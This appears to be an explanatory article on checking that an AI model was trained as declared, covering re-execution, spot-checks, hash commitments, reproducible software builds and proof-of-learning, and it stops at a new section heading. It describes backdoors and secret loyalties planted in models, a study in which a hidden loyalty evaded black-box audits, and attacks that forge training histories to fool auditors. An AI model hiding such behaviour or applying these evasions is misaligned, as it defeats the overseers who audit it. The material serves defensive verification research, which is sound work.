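# Re-running AI training to check that a model was trained as declared

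## What re-running a training run can check

Re-running training is a way of checking how a developer made an AI model. Present-day models acquire their behaviour from data, during a long computation that ends in a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Inspecting that file does not reveal which data went into it, or whether somebody altered it along the way. Anyone who relies on the model, including the developer's own management, must therefore take the word of the people who trained it, unless a separate team repeats some or all of the computation and sees whether the same weights come out. The team that ran the original training and declares how it did so is the trainer; the team that repeats the work is the auditor. (Research papers tend to say "prover" and "verifier".)

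Researchers have proposed this check for different purposes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) aims to let governments verify that companies and rival states follow agreed rules on large training runs. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is meant for clients who pay an outside firm to adapt a model and cannot see what the firm did. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is meant for scientific results that rest on a training run nobody else has repeated. A company could also use the same check on its own staff.

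### A training run as a computation

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights; a large language model has billions. Training usually begins with random values and improves them in small steps. In each step the program takes the next batch of examples from the data and runs them through the network (the forward pass). It then computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs were from the right ones. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A backward pass computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally the optimizer, which is the updating rule, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

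new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that the trainer sets. Optimizers in common use, such as Adam, also keep two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and use them to scale the next move.

Those averages matter to an auditor, because the weights alone do not determine what happens next. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, treat training as a state machine whose state includes the optimizer's averages, which take up twice as much space as the weights themselves. Xia and colleagues write a single step as

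T<sub>i</sub>: (S<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) → S<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>i</sub> is the batch and S<sub>i</sub> is the complete state after step i. In their system that state comprises the weights, the optimizer's averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data, and the internal state of the random number generator. An auditor who restores the weights but lacks one of the other items may follow a different path from a starting point that looks perfectly correct.

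A whole run is a chain of such steps from S<sub>0</sub> to the finished model. Checkpoints are copies of the state saved along the way. The training transcript is the declared record of the run. It consists of the starting weights, the data and its order, the code, the settings, the checkpoints, and the seeds, which are the numbers that start the random number generators. A generator started from the same seed produces the same numbers every time. In principle, then, the transcript determines the final weights, and an auditor who has it can recompute any part of the run.

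### What an insider could change

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the threat that motivates this check. It defines integrity as the absence of secret or unauthorized modifications to an AI system. An attacker might degrade a model or subvert it so that it works for them. One way to subvert a model is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a coding assistant writing insecure code when it recognises a government project. Another is a secret loyalty, a trained-in disposition to serve a person's or group's interests while concealing it. In the most sophisticated form, the model would scheme for its beneficiary in many kinds of situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this but may soon be able to.

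They consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Insiders have an advantage that matters for re-running, because most of the data for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, is private, and poisoning it generally requires inside access. Engineers have that access as part of their job. Executives can often override security controls, and can pass off unusual access as a business need.

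An insider can tamper with the chain of steps in only a few ways: feeding in a batch that is missing from the transcript, running extra steps that are missing from it, or replacing the state between two steps with an edited one. Substituting a model trained elsewhere is an extreme case of replacing the state. Each of these breaks the chain somewhere, leaving a declared state S<sub>i</sub> that does not follow from the declared S<sub>i−1</sub> and x<sub>i</sub>.

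Even a small alteration can plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They are less worried about direct changes to the weights, such as adding random noise, because the loss would jump and the jump would appear in the developer's logs. This is true of crude edits, but an edit that didn't change the loss would leave no such trace. For finished models, they recommend checksums, which show whether the file in use is the approved one. Checksums can't do this during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore name deterministic, replicable training runs, open to independent audit, as a promising direction for research.

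### Three checks and what a match would establish

The most thorough check is to repeat the whole run. The auditor generates the starting weights from the declared seed, trains on all the declared data in order, and compares the result with the delivered model. If the two match bit for bit, the declared inputs are enough to produce the delivered weights. The trainer may still have run other computations in secret, but the delivered model contains nothing from them that the declared inputs would not have produced anyway.

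The auditor needs to control the starting weights, because a trainer could otherwise cheat trivially by declaring the finished weights as the "random" starting weights, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A match also does not show that the declared data and code are harmless. Poisoned data that the trainer declares will have the same effect in both runs, and so will a malicious instruction in training code that the auditor runs without reading. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-1B* that such an audit can help the auditor identify biases a model may have, but does not remove them. The main practical objection is the computing power required. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every run would need as much as all AI developers combined.

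A spot-check is cheaper. The auditor picks some segments of the run at random, restores the checkpoint at the start of each, re-executes the steps in between, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a run, including the architecture, the settings and the data. This is plausible for properties that pervade the run. If the trainer used a different learning rate throughout, any segment will expose it. It is much less plausible for an alteration confined to one place, as the arithmetic of sampling makes clear. If k of a run's N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

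P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Xia and colleagues work this out for ten checks in a run of 200 steps. The chance is 41% if ten steps are false, 23% if five are, and 5% if only one is. With a single false step the formula reduces to s/N, so an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding it must re-execute 95% of the run.

If an insider alters the training state, every later step can still follow correctly from the altered state and pass the check. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe their spot-check as a bound on how much of a run a trainer can fake. An auditor must check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth fabricated. At the sampling rates in their experiments, a trainer who tampered with one segment to plant a backdoor would have escaped detection in 88% to 98.5% of cases. A match in a spot-check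 shows that the sampled segments are genuine and that large-scale fabrication is unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a brief intervention, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The remaining option is to train a new model on the declared data with new seeds and compare its behaviour with the original's. This check does not need the trainer's checkpoints. Comparing the weights would not help, because different starting weights lead to different final weights even if the original was trained as declared. If undeclared data gave the original model a secret loyalty, the new model will lack it, so their behaviour will differ, but the auditor will find it difficult to detect the difference.

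Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, illustrate how hard it can be to find a hidden behaviour by prompting a model. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, to encourage extreme acts in favour of a particular politician, but only when the user already showed signs of extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. In ordinary conversations, the models' word probabilities hardly differed from those of the original models. Lamerton and Roger then tried five prompting techniques to reveal the loyalty. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, the detection rate was 0% for every model and technique, even if the auditor knew the triggering condition. When the auditor knew the name, the rate ranged from 0% to 17%.

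A freshly trained model for comparison might have helped these auditors, who did not have one. But a comparison only reveals differences on the prompts someone tries, and in this case very few prompts would have revealed any. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that neither has hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data, where an AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples, although less precisely when these made up a smaller share of the data. This is a considerable argument for re-execution over behavioural comparison, because re-execution ties the weights to a specific dataset that people can read.

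### Why the trainer must commit first

A spot-check works only if the trainer cannot change the transcript after learning which segments the auditor will examine. Otherwise, the trainer could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. Cryptographic hashes prevent this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. By publishing the hash of a checkpoint, the trainer commits to that checkpoint without disclosing the weights, and cannot later pass off a different file as the original. If someone might guess the file's contents, the trainer adds a random string before hashing, as Xia and colleagues do.

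A trainer can use a Merkle tree to commit to all of a run's checkpoints at once. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a checkpoint belonged to the set, the trainer provides it along with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 1,024 checkpoints, that means ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

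The tree also helps settle disputes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the auditor repeats the training, builds a second tree and compares the roots. If the roots differ, the two parties work down the branches until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier one matches and the later one does not. A judge then needs to examine only the steps between them. Arun and colleagues use a similar search, but the parties save few checkpoints at first and recompute finer ones only inside the disputed stretch. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this means re-executing less than 6% of the run.

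The trainer completes the run and publishes the root before anyone draws the random numbers that select the segments. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists both conditions, binding commitments and unpredictable selection, among the assumptions on which its scheme depends. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the randomness from something that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the next block of a public blockchain. They also identify a weakness in their own design, which reveals the draws in stages during training. Once the agreed number of draws has appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

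Shavit would go further and have the trainer commit to the settings and the data order before training begins. The trainer does not yet know which model the run will produce, and so cannot construct a false history that ends in that model. This scheme is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

A hash commitment proves only that a file has not changed since the trainer hashed it, and a trainer can hash a fabricated checkpoint as easily as a real one. Plausible logs do not help much either. Nguyen and colleagues filled the missing part of a run with slightly altered copies of genuine training statistics, and none of their statistical detectors could tell the result from an honest run. Re-execution tests whether the declared computation produces the files. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine commitments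 with re-execution, using a chained record of every update and occasional replays of randomly chosen ones.

The hashes must also show that each segment begins with the checkpoint at which the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the delivered model. Otherwise a trainer could present the records of an honest run and deliver a different model.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Comparing hashes works only if honest computations agree to the last bit, and by default they often do not. This is because computers store fractions and large numbers as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every operation to the nearest value they can store. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1 in the common 16-bit format, whose largest finite value is 65504. Adding the first two numbers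 first gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because −65503 rounds to −65504.

- Adding from the left, 65504 − 65504 is 0, and 0 + 1 is **1**.
- Adding the last two first, −65504 + 1 should be −65503. At this size the format can store only every 32nd whole number, so the result rounds back to −65504, and 65504 − 65504 is **0**.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) computes them by splitting the work among thousands of parallel threads and combining the partial results, in an order that can depend on the software, the chip's design, and delays in fetching data from memory. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a different total, and both totals are valid under the rules of the number format. The differences are usually tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Two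 runs that both follow the declared procedure from identical inputs can therefore produce weights that gradually diverge.

People often confuse two degrees of protection against this, determinism and bitwise reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues define determinism as getting the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it runs slower. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter and also requires identical bits across different hardware, such as two models of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues showed that determinism does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility. They trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and seed and with deterministic settings switched on, and the runs still diverged.

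An auditor with the trainer's exact hardware and software needs only determinism, and any mismatch is a sign that something differs from the declaration. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit this way on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. An auditor with different chips needs either bitwise reproducibility or a tolerance, which is a difference between the original and replayed weights small enough to accept as rounding error. A tolerance makes the check much easier but gives a dishonest trainer some room to hide a change.

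## Reproducible software builds

Ordinary software has a similar gap between what people can read and what they run. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer executes. Most users download the binary ready-made. Anyone may read, change and share the source code of free software, but reading it is little help if somebody altered the binary before it reached the user. Since about 2011, a growing number of free-software projects have addressed this by making sure that the same source always compiles to a bit-for-bit identical binary. Other people can then compile the source themselves and check that the result matches the published binary. Developers call this a reproducible build, and it is the closest thing to a working precedent for re-running training.

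### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

A rebuild is only as trustworthy as the tools that perform it. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes a two-part attack that shows why. He first altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary, and restored the original source. From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contained both alterations, even though they no longer appeared in any source code.

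Recompiling does not expose this attack, because the corrupted compiler reproduces itself bit for bit when it compiles its own clean source.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first appeared in 2005) sets out a remedy that Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998 and that requires a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s<sub>A</sub> its declared source, and T the second compiler, and let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from source s. The check runs as follows.

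1. Compile s<sub>A</sub> with A and confirm that c(s<sub>A</sub>, A) = A. This shows only that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile s<sub>A</sub> with T, which gives a new compiler B<sub>1</sub> = c(s<sub>A</sub>, T). Its bits differ from A's, because T translates source into machine instructions in its own way, but it behaves as s<sub>A</sub> prescribes.
3. Compile s<sub>A</sub> again, this time with B<sub>1</sub>, which gives B<sub>2</sub> = c(s<sub>A</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>). Compare B<sub>2</sub> with A.

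If A has not been tampered with, A and B<sub>1</sub> are two translations of the same program. They behave alike, so they produce the same output when they compile the same source, and B<sub>2</sub> equals A exactly. If A contains Thompson's alterations, B<sub>2</sub> will differ from A because it will lack them, since A was not used in the second and third steps.

T can be very slow, and it can even contain malicious code, provided that this code does not affect s<sub>A</sub> in the same way as the code hidden in A. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way, which is harder the less they have in common, so Wheeler recommends a T from different developers, from an earlier period, or for a different kind of machine. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers,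 including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small compiler deliberately corrupted for the test.

The method requires the two binaries to be identical. They may differ slightly, for example because each contains the time it was compiled, and Wheeler concludes that proving such differences harmless is extremely difficult when an adversary may have caused them. The same difficulty arises if re-executed training only has to match the original within a tolerance.

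### How Debian made its builds repeatable

Most software builds were not reproducible when developers first tested them on a large scale. Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, distributes tens of thousands of programs as packages. In September 2013, one of its developers built 5,240 of these packages twice, at different times and in different folders. Only 24% came out identical, according to *History* by Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work across free software.

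Builds of the same source code differed mostly for trivial reasons. Build tools wrote the current time into their output and processed files in whatever order the disk returned them, and compilers recorded the full path of the source folder to help with debugging. These differences didn't affect what a program did, but they changed its bits, and a malicious change could be hidden among them.

To keep timestamps from varying between builds, Debian's developers replaced the current time with the date of the latest entry in the package's list of changes. In 2015 they introduced SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that specifies which date build tools should use. A separate tool strips leftover timestamps from finished files. Sorting the files before processing them keeps their order the same in every build.

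File paths were harder to standardize. The developers first instructed the compiler to substitute a standard path, but the compiler also recorded its instructions, which included the original path. They then tried to correct the paths after compilation, but the compiler had stored them in a table whose order still depended on the original paths. In 2014 they gave up and agreed that everyone should build in the same folder. They also designed a .buildinfo file to record the folder and tool versions. An auditor who copies the trainer's exact hardware and software similarly accepts having to match the original environment.

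*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that by May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release, codenamed forky, and 98.3% of those that work on any processor. Reproducible Builds also runs a harsher test, which deliberately varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of difference. In that test, 95.4% of the packages for PC processors match.

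Debian has also begun to enforce reproducibility. Its policy since 2017 had been that packages should be reproducible, and in May 2026 *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks an update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible. Levsen adds that the release team can grant exceptions and that older packages which never reproduced may stay for now. In his view, reaching 100% is now a political decision rather than a technical problem.

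Other collections of software are well behind. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 releases from PyPI, the main library of Python packages, in which two automatic rebuild tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of releases. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. The program applies a tolerance to software, so Wheeler's warning is relevant here too, since an attacker can look for a change that the program ignores.

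Software can also become harder to reproduce over time. In a second study in the July report, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, a catalogue of free apps, had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% could still be built, and most of the failures happened because other software the apps needed had disappeared. Of the versions that could be built, 94% still matched the originals. To allow a later audit, an AI developer would have to archive the whole software environment along with the data and checkpoints, and probably keep some of the old chips.

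### Rebuilders and signers

Debian's packages come with .buildinfo files that record the versions of the build tools, so anyone can set up a rebuilder. The usual program for this, rebuilderd, takes a package that Debian distributes, restores the recorded tool versions, compiles the source again, compares the result with the distributed file, and publishes the outcome. Users can run a command that lists which packages on their computer have failed this test. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had failed.

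Levsen counts five or six such rebuilders for Debian and wants more, asking his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" A single rebuilder can be dishonest or compromised too. In a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, the speaker wanted users to be able to choose how many people must have built a package identically before their computer would install it.

The Tor Project has several people build Tor Browser, which hides its users' identity and location, before releasing it. It adopted Gitian, a tool that Bitcoin developers wrote in 2011 so that users could trust the software holding their money. *Deterministic Builds Part Two*, by the Tor Project, explains that Gitian runs each build in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, so that different people's builds start from the same conditions. Several builders then sign the full set of packages, according to the Tor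 Project. If an attacker has corrupted one builder's machine, that builder's files will not match the others'.

Reproducible builds also protect the people who make them. Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* lists among their benefits that outsiders have less reason to pressure release engineers into inserting backdoors, because one engineer's compliance no longer achieves much. An employee who controls a training run alone is in a similar position to a lone release engineer. If a second team had to get a matching result, that employee would be less useful to a spy or a blackmailer.

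### SolarWinds and xz

Two well-known attacks show where rebuilding works and where it fails. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites the first, the SolarWinds compromise, as evidence that tampering during a build is a real danger. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers placed malware on the company's build server. When Orion began compiling, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update in 2020. The company's stored source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor.

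A rebuild would very probably have caught this. A second team compiling the stored source on a separate machine would have produced a binary without the backdoor, and the two binaries would have differed. The second machine would have had to be out of the attackers' reach, and Orion's build would have had to be reproducible, or the team might have attributed the difference to timestamps. Orion was proprietary, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it, but Wheeler points out that a trusted organisation can check private source and publish only the hashes.

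The xz attack of 2024 was carried out through the source files. Almost every version of Linux includes xz, a program and library for compressing data. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and released two versions with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of servers through their remote-login service. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data in the project's public repository. The script that extracted this code and built it into the library was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files from which Linux distributions compile their packages. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

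Rebuilding from the release archive would not have caught the backdoor, because the rebuilder would have run the same script and obtained the same backdoored library, bit for bit. Wheeler notes that, in general, a match shows only that the source and binary correspond, so if the source contains a Trojan horse, the binary will too.

An earlier comparison, between the release archive and the public repository, could have exposed the extra script. But archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons, such as maintainers adding automatically generated files. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that compares file contents to find which repository version a release came from. On 2,984 Python packages, the usual method, relying on version labels, failed for 15% and left more than 10.3 million repository changes to examine. VCAligner reduced this to fewer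 than 65,000. Even so, Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could have put the script there too, where only a careful reader would have found it.

Fully re-executing a training run should expose an undeclared batch or an edit to the weights, which are the training counterparts of the SolarWinds attack. It would not expose poisoned data in the declared dataset, the counterpart of the xz backdoor, because the re-run would train on the same data and reproduce its effects.

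### From compiling to training

| | Compiling a program | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared input | Source code that people wrote and can review | A dataset too large for people to read in full, with code, settings and seeds |
| What processes it | A compiler and other build tools | A training stack: machine-learning framework, GPU libraries, drivers and chips |
| Innocent causes of a mismatch | Timestamps, file order, folder paths | Order of additions on the GPU, unrecorded random choices, different hardware |
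| Effect of a small difference | Often stays in one part of the file | Spreads to the weights in all later steps |
| Time to repeat | Often minutes on one computer | Up to months on thousands of GPUs |

Debugging is much harder for training runs than for software builds because errors spread differently. When two binaries differ, a developer can often recognise a date or a folder name in the bytes that don't match. The cause is not visible in this way when two sets of final weights differ, so the auditor has to search the checkpoints.

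Wheeler's method doesn't work for training either. It allows the second compiler to be quite different from the first because, in the third step, two compilers that behave alike produce identical output. Training has no such step, so an auditor who replaces the trainer's software with an independent version will probably get slightly different weights because of rounding, and can't convert them into the trainer's. If the auditor keeps the trainer's software so that the weights match exactly, any malicious code in it will run in both computations, as in Thompson's attack. The auditor therefore has to inspect the software stack, obtain its parts from a separate source, or use an independent stack designed to round in exactly the same way.

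Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, tries to adapt the practice to AI all the same. Copyleft is the licensing rule that anyone who distributes a modified free program must share its source on the same terms. Hatta argues that it worked because source and binary correspond, and that AI needs reproducible training to restore this correspondence. Publishing a description of the data would not be enough, because a similar dataset will not give identical weights. He proposes seven requirements, with advanced systems that improve themselves in mind:

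1. Developers list every input, including the exact data, preprocessing code, settings, starting weights or seed, the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and a description of software and hardware that others can check by hash.
2. The training process gives identical bits from identical inputs. Where that is impracticable, developers state in advance the tolerance and the statistical test that will decide whether a result counts as a match.
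3. Developers either specify the hardware or supply software that removes the differences between chips.
4. Independent bodies repeat the training, or at least run the finished model again, and publish hashes of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log, which nobody can rewrite, of each change to its code, data and weights.
6. Each such change leaves the system's later training reproducible too.
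7. The cost stays low enough for people to comply.

The first three largely adapt Debian's practice to AI, expanding the .buildinfo file into a complete training transcript. The fourth includes the option of only running the finished model, which is a much weaker check than it looks because it confirms what the model outputs but not how the trainer produced it. Hatta describes the sixth as a research target that no existing design has been shown to meet.

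He accepts that most organisations cannot reasonably be asked to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full at 2026 prices. He would begin with small, specialised models and let outsiders rebuild only a sample of the training. He acknowledges the objection that such rules could favour large companies, which can best afford them, and answers that obligations should grow with the size of the model and that neutral bodies should run the checks.

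Sampling departs further from software practice than Hatta's brief discussion suggests. Debian's rebuilders compile the whole package, so a match covers all of it, whereas a spot-check would probably miss a change as small as the single file that the SolarWinds attackers replaced.

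## Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Proof-of-learning is a protocol for spot-checking a training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposed it mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights does not have the checkpoints that led to them. The real owner can therefore present a training history that the thief cannot match, unless forging one takes less computation than training the model. Jia and colleagues also intended the protocol for companies that spread training over computers they do not control.

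A dishonest insider is a different kind of opponent, because they already have the real training history and need to falsify only part of it. But an auditor would check both opponents' records in much the same way, and researchers have spent several years trying to fool that check.

### What the trainer logs and the auditor replays

The trainer trains the model as usual and keeps four records: the weights every m steps, a list of the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts the records so that only the auditor can read them, signs them, and publishes the signature with a timestamp. The data can stay private until the auditor asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the trainer from inventing data later to fit the logged weights.

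The auditor first checks the starting weights. Training software draws these at random from a known distribution, so the auditor can apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to judge whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. One image classifier failed the test after an average of seven training steps and another after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. A trainer therefore cannot pass off finished weights as random ones. If the run started from an existing model, the trainer must supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start.

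Next, the auditor loads a logged checkpoint W<sub>t</sub>, runs m training steps on the declared batches, and compares the result W′<sub>t+m</sub> with the next logged checkpoint W<sub>t+m</sub>. The segment passes if

d(W′<sub>t+m</sub>, W<sub>t+m</sub>) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

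The tolerance must exceed the measured reproduction error, which is the largest distance that rounding causes between an honest segment and its replay. It must also be well below the measured reference distance, which is the distance between two models that share an architecture and dataset but have different starting weights and data order. If the tolerance were as large as the reference distance, the auditor would accept an unrelated model as a successful replay.

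Checking every segment would mean repeating the run, so Jia and colleagues have the auditor check only the Q largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data). An update here is the change in the weights from one logged checkpoint to the next. They chose the largest updates because honest training usually moves in small steps, whereas a forged history is likely to contain a jump. For example, a thief might train a new model briefly from random weights, switch to the stolen model, and fine-tune it for one epoch. Every step of this history is genuine except the switch. In their experiments, the switch was far larger than any honest update, so checking the single largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. That took 200 checks in a run of 78,000 steps. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the switch.

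### The first experiments

Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-50. They trained these on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training images sorted into 10 and 100 categories. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. They reported reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance, so 0 means a perfect replay and 1 means a result as far away as an unrelated model.

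Replaying ResNet-20's training one step at a time, starting each step from a logged checkpoint, gave an error of 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches gave an error of 0.955. Rounding differences alone made the replayed model almost as different from the original as an independently trained model would be.

PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has settings that make some operations deterministic. These reduced the whole-run error for ResNet-20 to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help with ResNet-50, probably because its randomness came mainly from operations the settings did not cover. Jia and colleagues concluded that an auditor cannot reproduce an entire run and should compare short segments instead. Their mathematical argument for this assumes fresh random noise in every step.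 Xia and colleagues later showed, by replaying training exactly, that this noise is absent on matched hardware with fully deterministic software.

Short segments require storing more checkpoints. Developers often save a checkpoint once per epoch anyway, and the error over one epoch was still well below 1. But an auditor who checks Q segments of m steps in each of E epochs re-runs E × Q × m steps. If each epoch is a single segment, checking even one per epoch means repeating the entire run. To save computing time, the auditor needs the trainer to save checkpoints more than once per epoch.

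Jia and colleagues also tried to forge a training history by working backwards from the finished weights. Each backward step requires computing at least one gradient, which is also most of the computation in a forward step, and the starting weights they reached did not look random. They conjectured that working backwards would always take at least as much computation as training, but could not prove it.

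### Forging a history for less than the cost of training

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced forgeries without working backwards. The forgeries passed the check and took less computation than honest training. The protocol assumed that a forger could modify the training data, so they changed the images in ways that people could not see but that left the model almost nothing to learn from them. An auditor who replayed a forged segment therefore ended up very near its starting point, and the forged checkpoints were so close together that this was also within the tolerance of the next one.

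They used the same two classifiers and datasets, and added ResNet-18 on ten categories of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The honest CIFAR runs took 78,000 steps. By their count, each forged step took as much computation as 31 gradient computations, so a forgery took less computation than training if it had fewer than about 2,500 steps. On CIFAR-10, a forgery of about 1,000 steps was enough, which took 40% of the computation of honest training. The saving was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where forgeries needed at least 1,300 steps to pass and took as long as honest training at 1,700. A faster version of the attack could run 4,000 steps before it took as long as honest training. The attack also worked when the forger and the real owner had entirely different halves of CIFAR-10, so the auditor could not expose it by looking for altered copies of the owner's images.

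Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack fails if the auditor knows the dataset beforehand and can check that nobody has changed it. Two hospitals disputing ownership of a model might not be able to assure an auditor of this. A company auditing its own staff could store a hashed copy of the dataset before training begins, which would make the attack of little use to an insider.

Congyu Fang and the original protocol's seven authors examined its weaknesses more thoroughly in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed that the protocol was vulnerable but thought the earlier attack depended on settings that favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps, which require a large tolerance. When Fang and colleagues made both the segments and the tolerance ten times smaller on CIFAR-100, the attack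 no longer worked. They pointed out that the auditor should choose the segment length.

They then presented two attacks of their own, using the same models and datasets. The first exploits the fixed tolerance. When neighbouring checkpoints are much closer together than δ, the test cannot distinguish training from no change at all. A forger can therefore invent a series of checkpoints that barely differ and declare settings under which the replay barely changes the weights either. This forgery requires no training, and it passed even when the auditor checked every segment. They estimate that inventing a checkpoint takes at most as much compute as one forward pass, while a real training step takes about as much as three. The forgery therefore takes at most a third of the compute of honest training if the trainer logs every step, and about one three-hundredth if the trainer logs every hundredth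 step.

The second attack exploits the rule of checking the largest updates. A forger who knows that the auditor will check five updates per epoch can compute five unusually large ones honestly and invent the rest. In the experiments, the auditor selected those five every time. The rule had seemed much more efficient than random sampling, but that depended on the forger not planning for it. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this problem in their original paper and suggested adding some random checks.

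These attacks have fairly simple remedies. For the first, Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved. If g is the logged movement over a segment and g′ is the replayed movement, the segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the movement. Setting α to 1 defeated every attack known at the time. It also requires the two movements to point in roughly the same direction, because when the difference between two arrows is shorter than either arrow, the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. That is still a loose requirement, and a patient trainer might push the weights slightly off course in every segment while staying inside it. For the second attack, the auditor can draw segments at random after the trainer has committed to the whole run.

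A bit-for-bit comparison would also defeat the attacks by Zhang and colleagues and the first attack by Fang and colleagues, because they all rely on a tolerance. It would not stop Fang and colleagues' second attack, because the auditor never checks the forged segments.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove a protocol of this kind secure. Someone may still find a way to construct, with little computation, a training history in which every step is valid and which ends at a given set of weights. Fang and colleagues tried to do this and failed. In one experiment, they took a model with different starting weights and tested every image in the training set, and none would have moved the model closer to the target weights. This is encouraging for disputes over stolen models, but less reassuring about insiders, who already have a valid history and might only need to disguise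 a few steps of it.

### Different data, almost the same update

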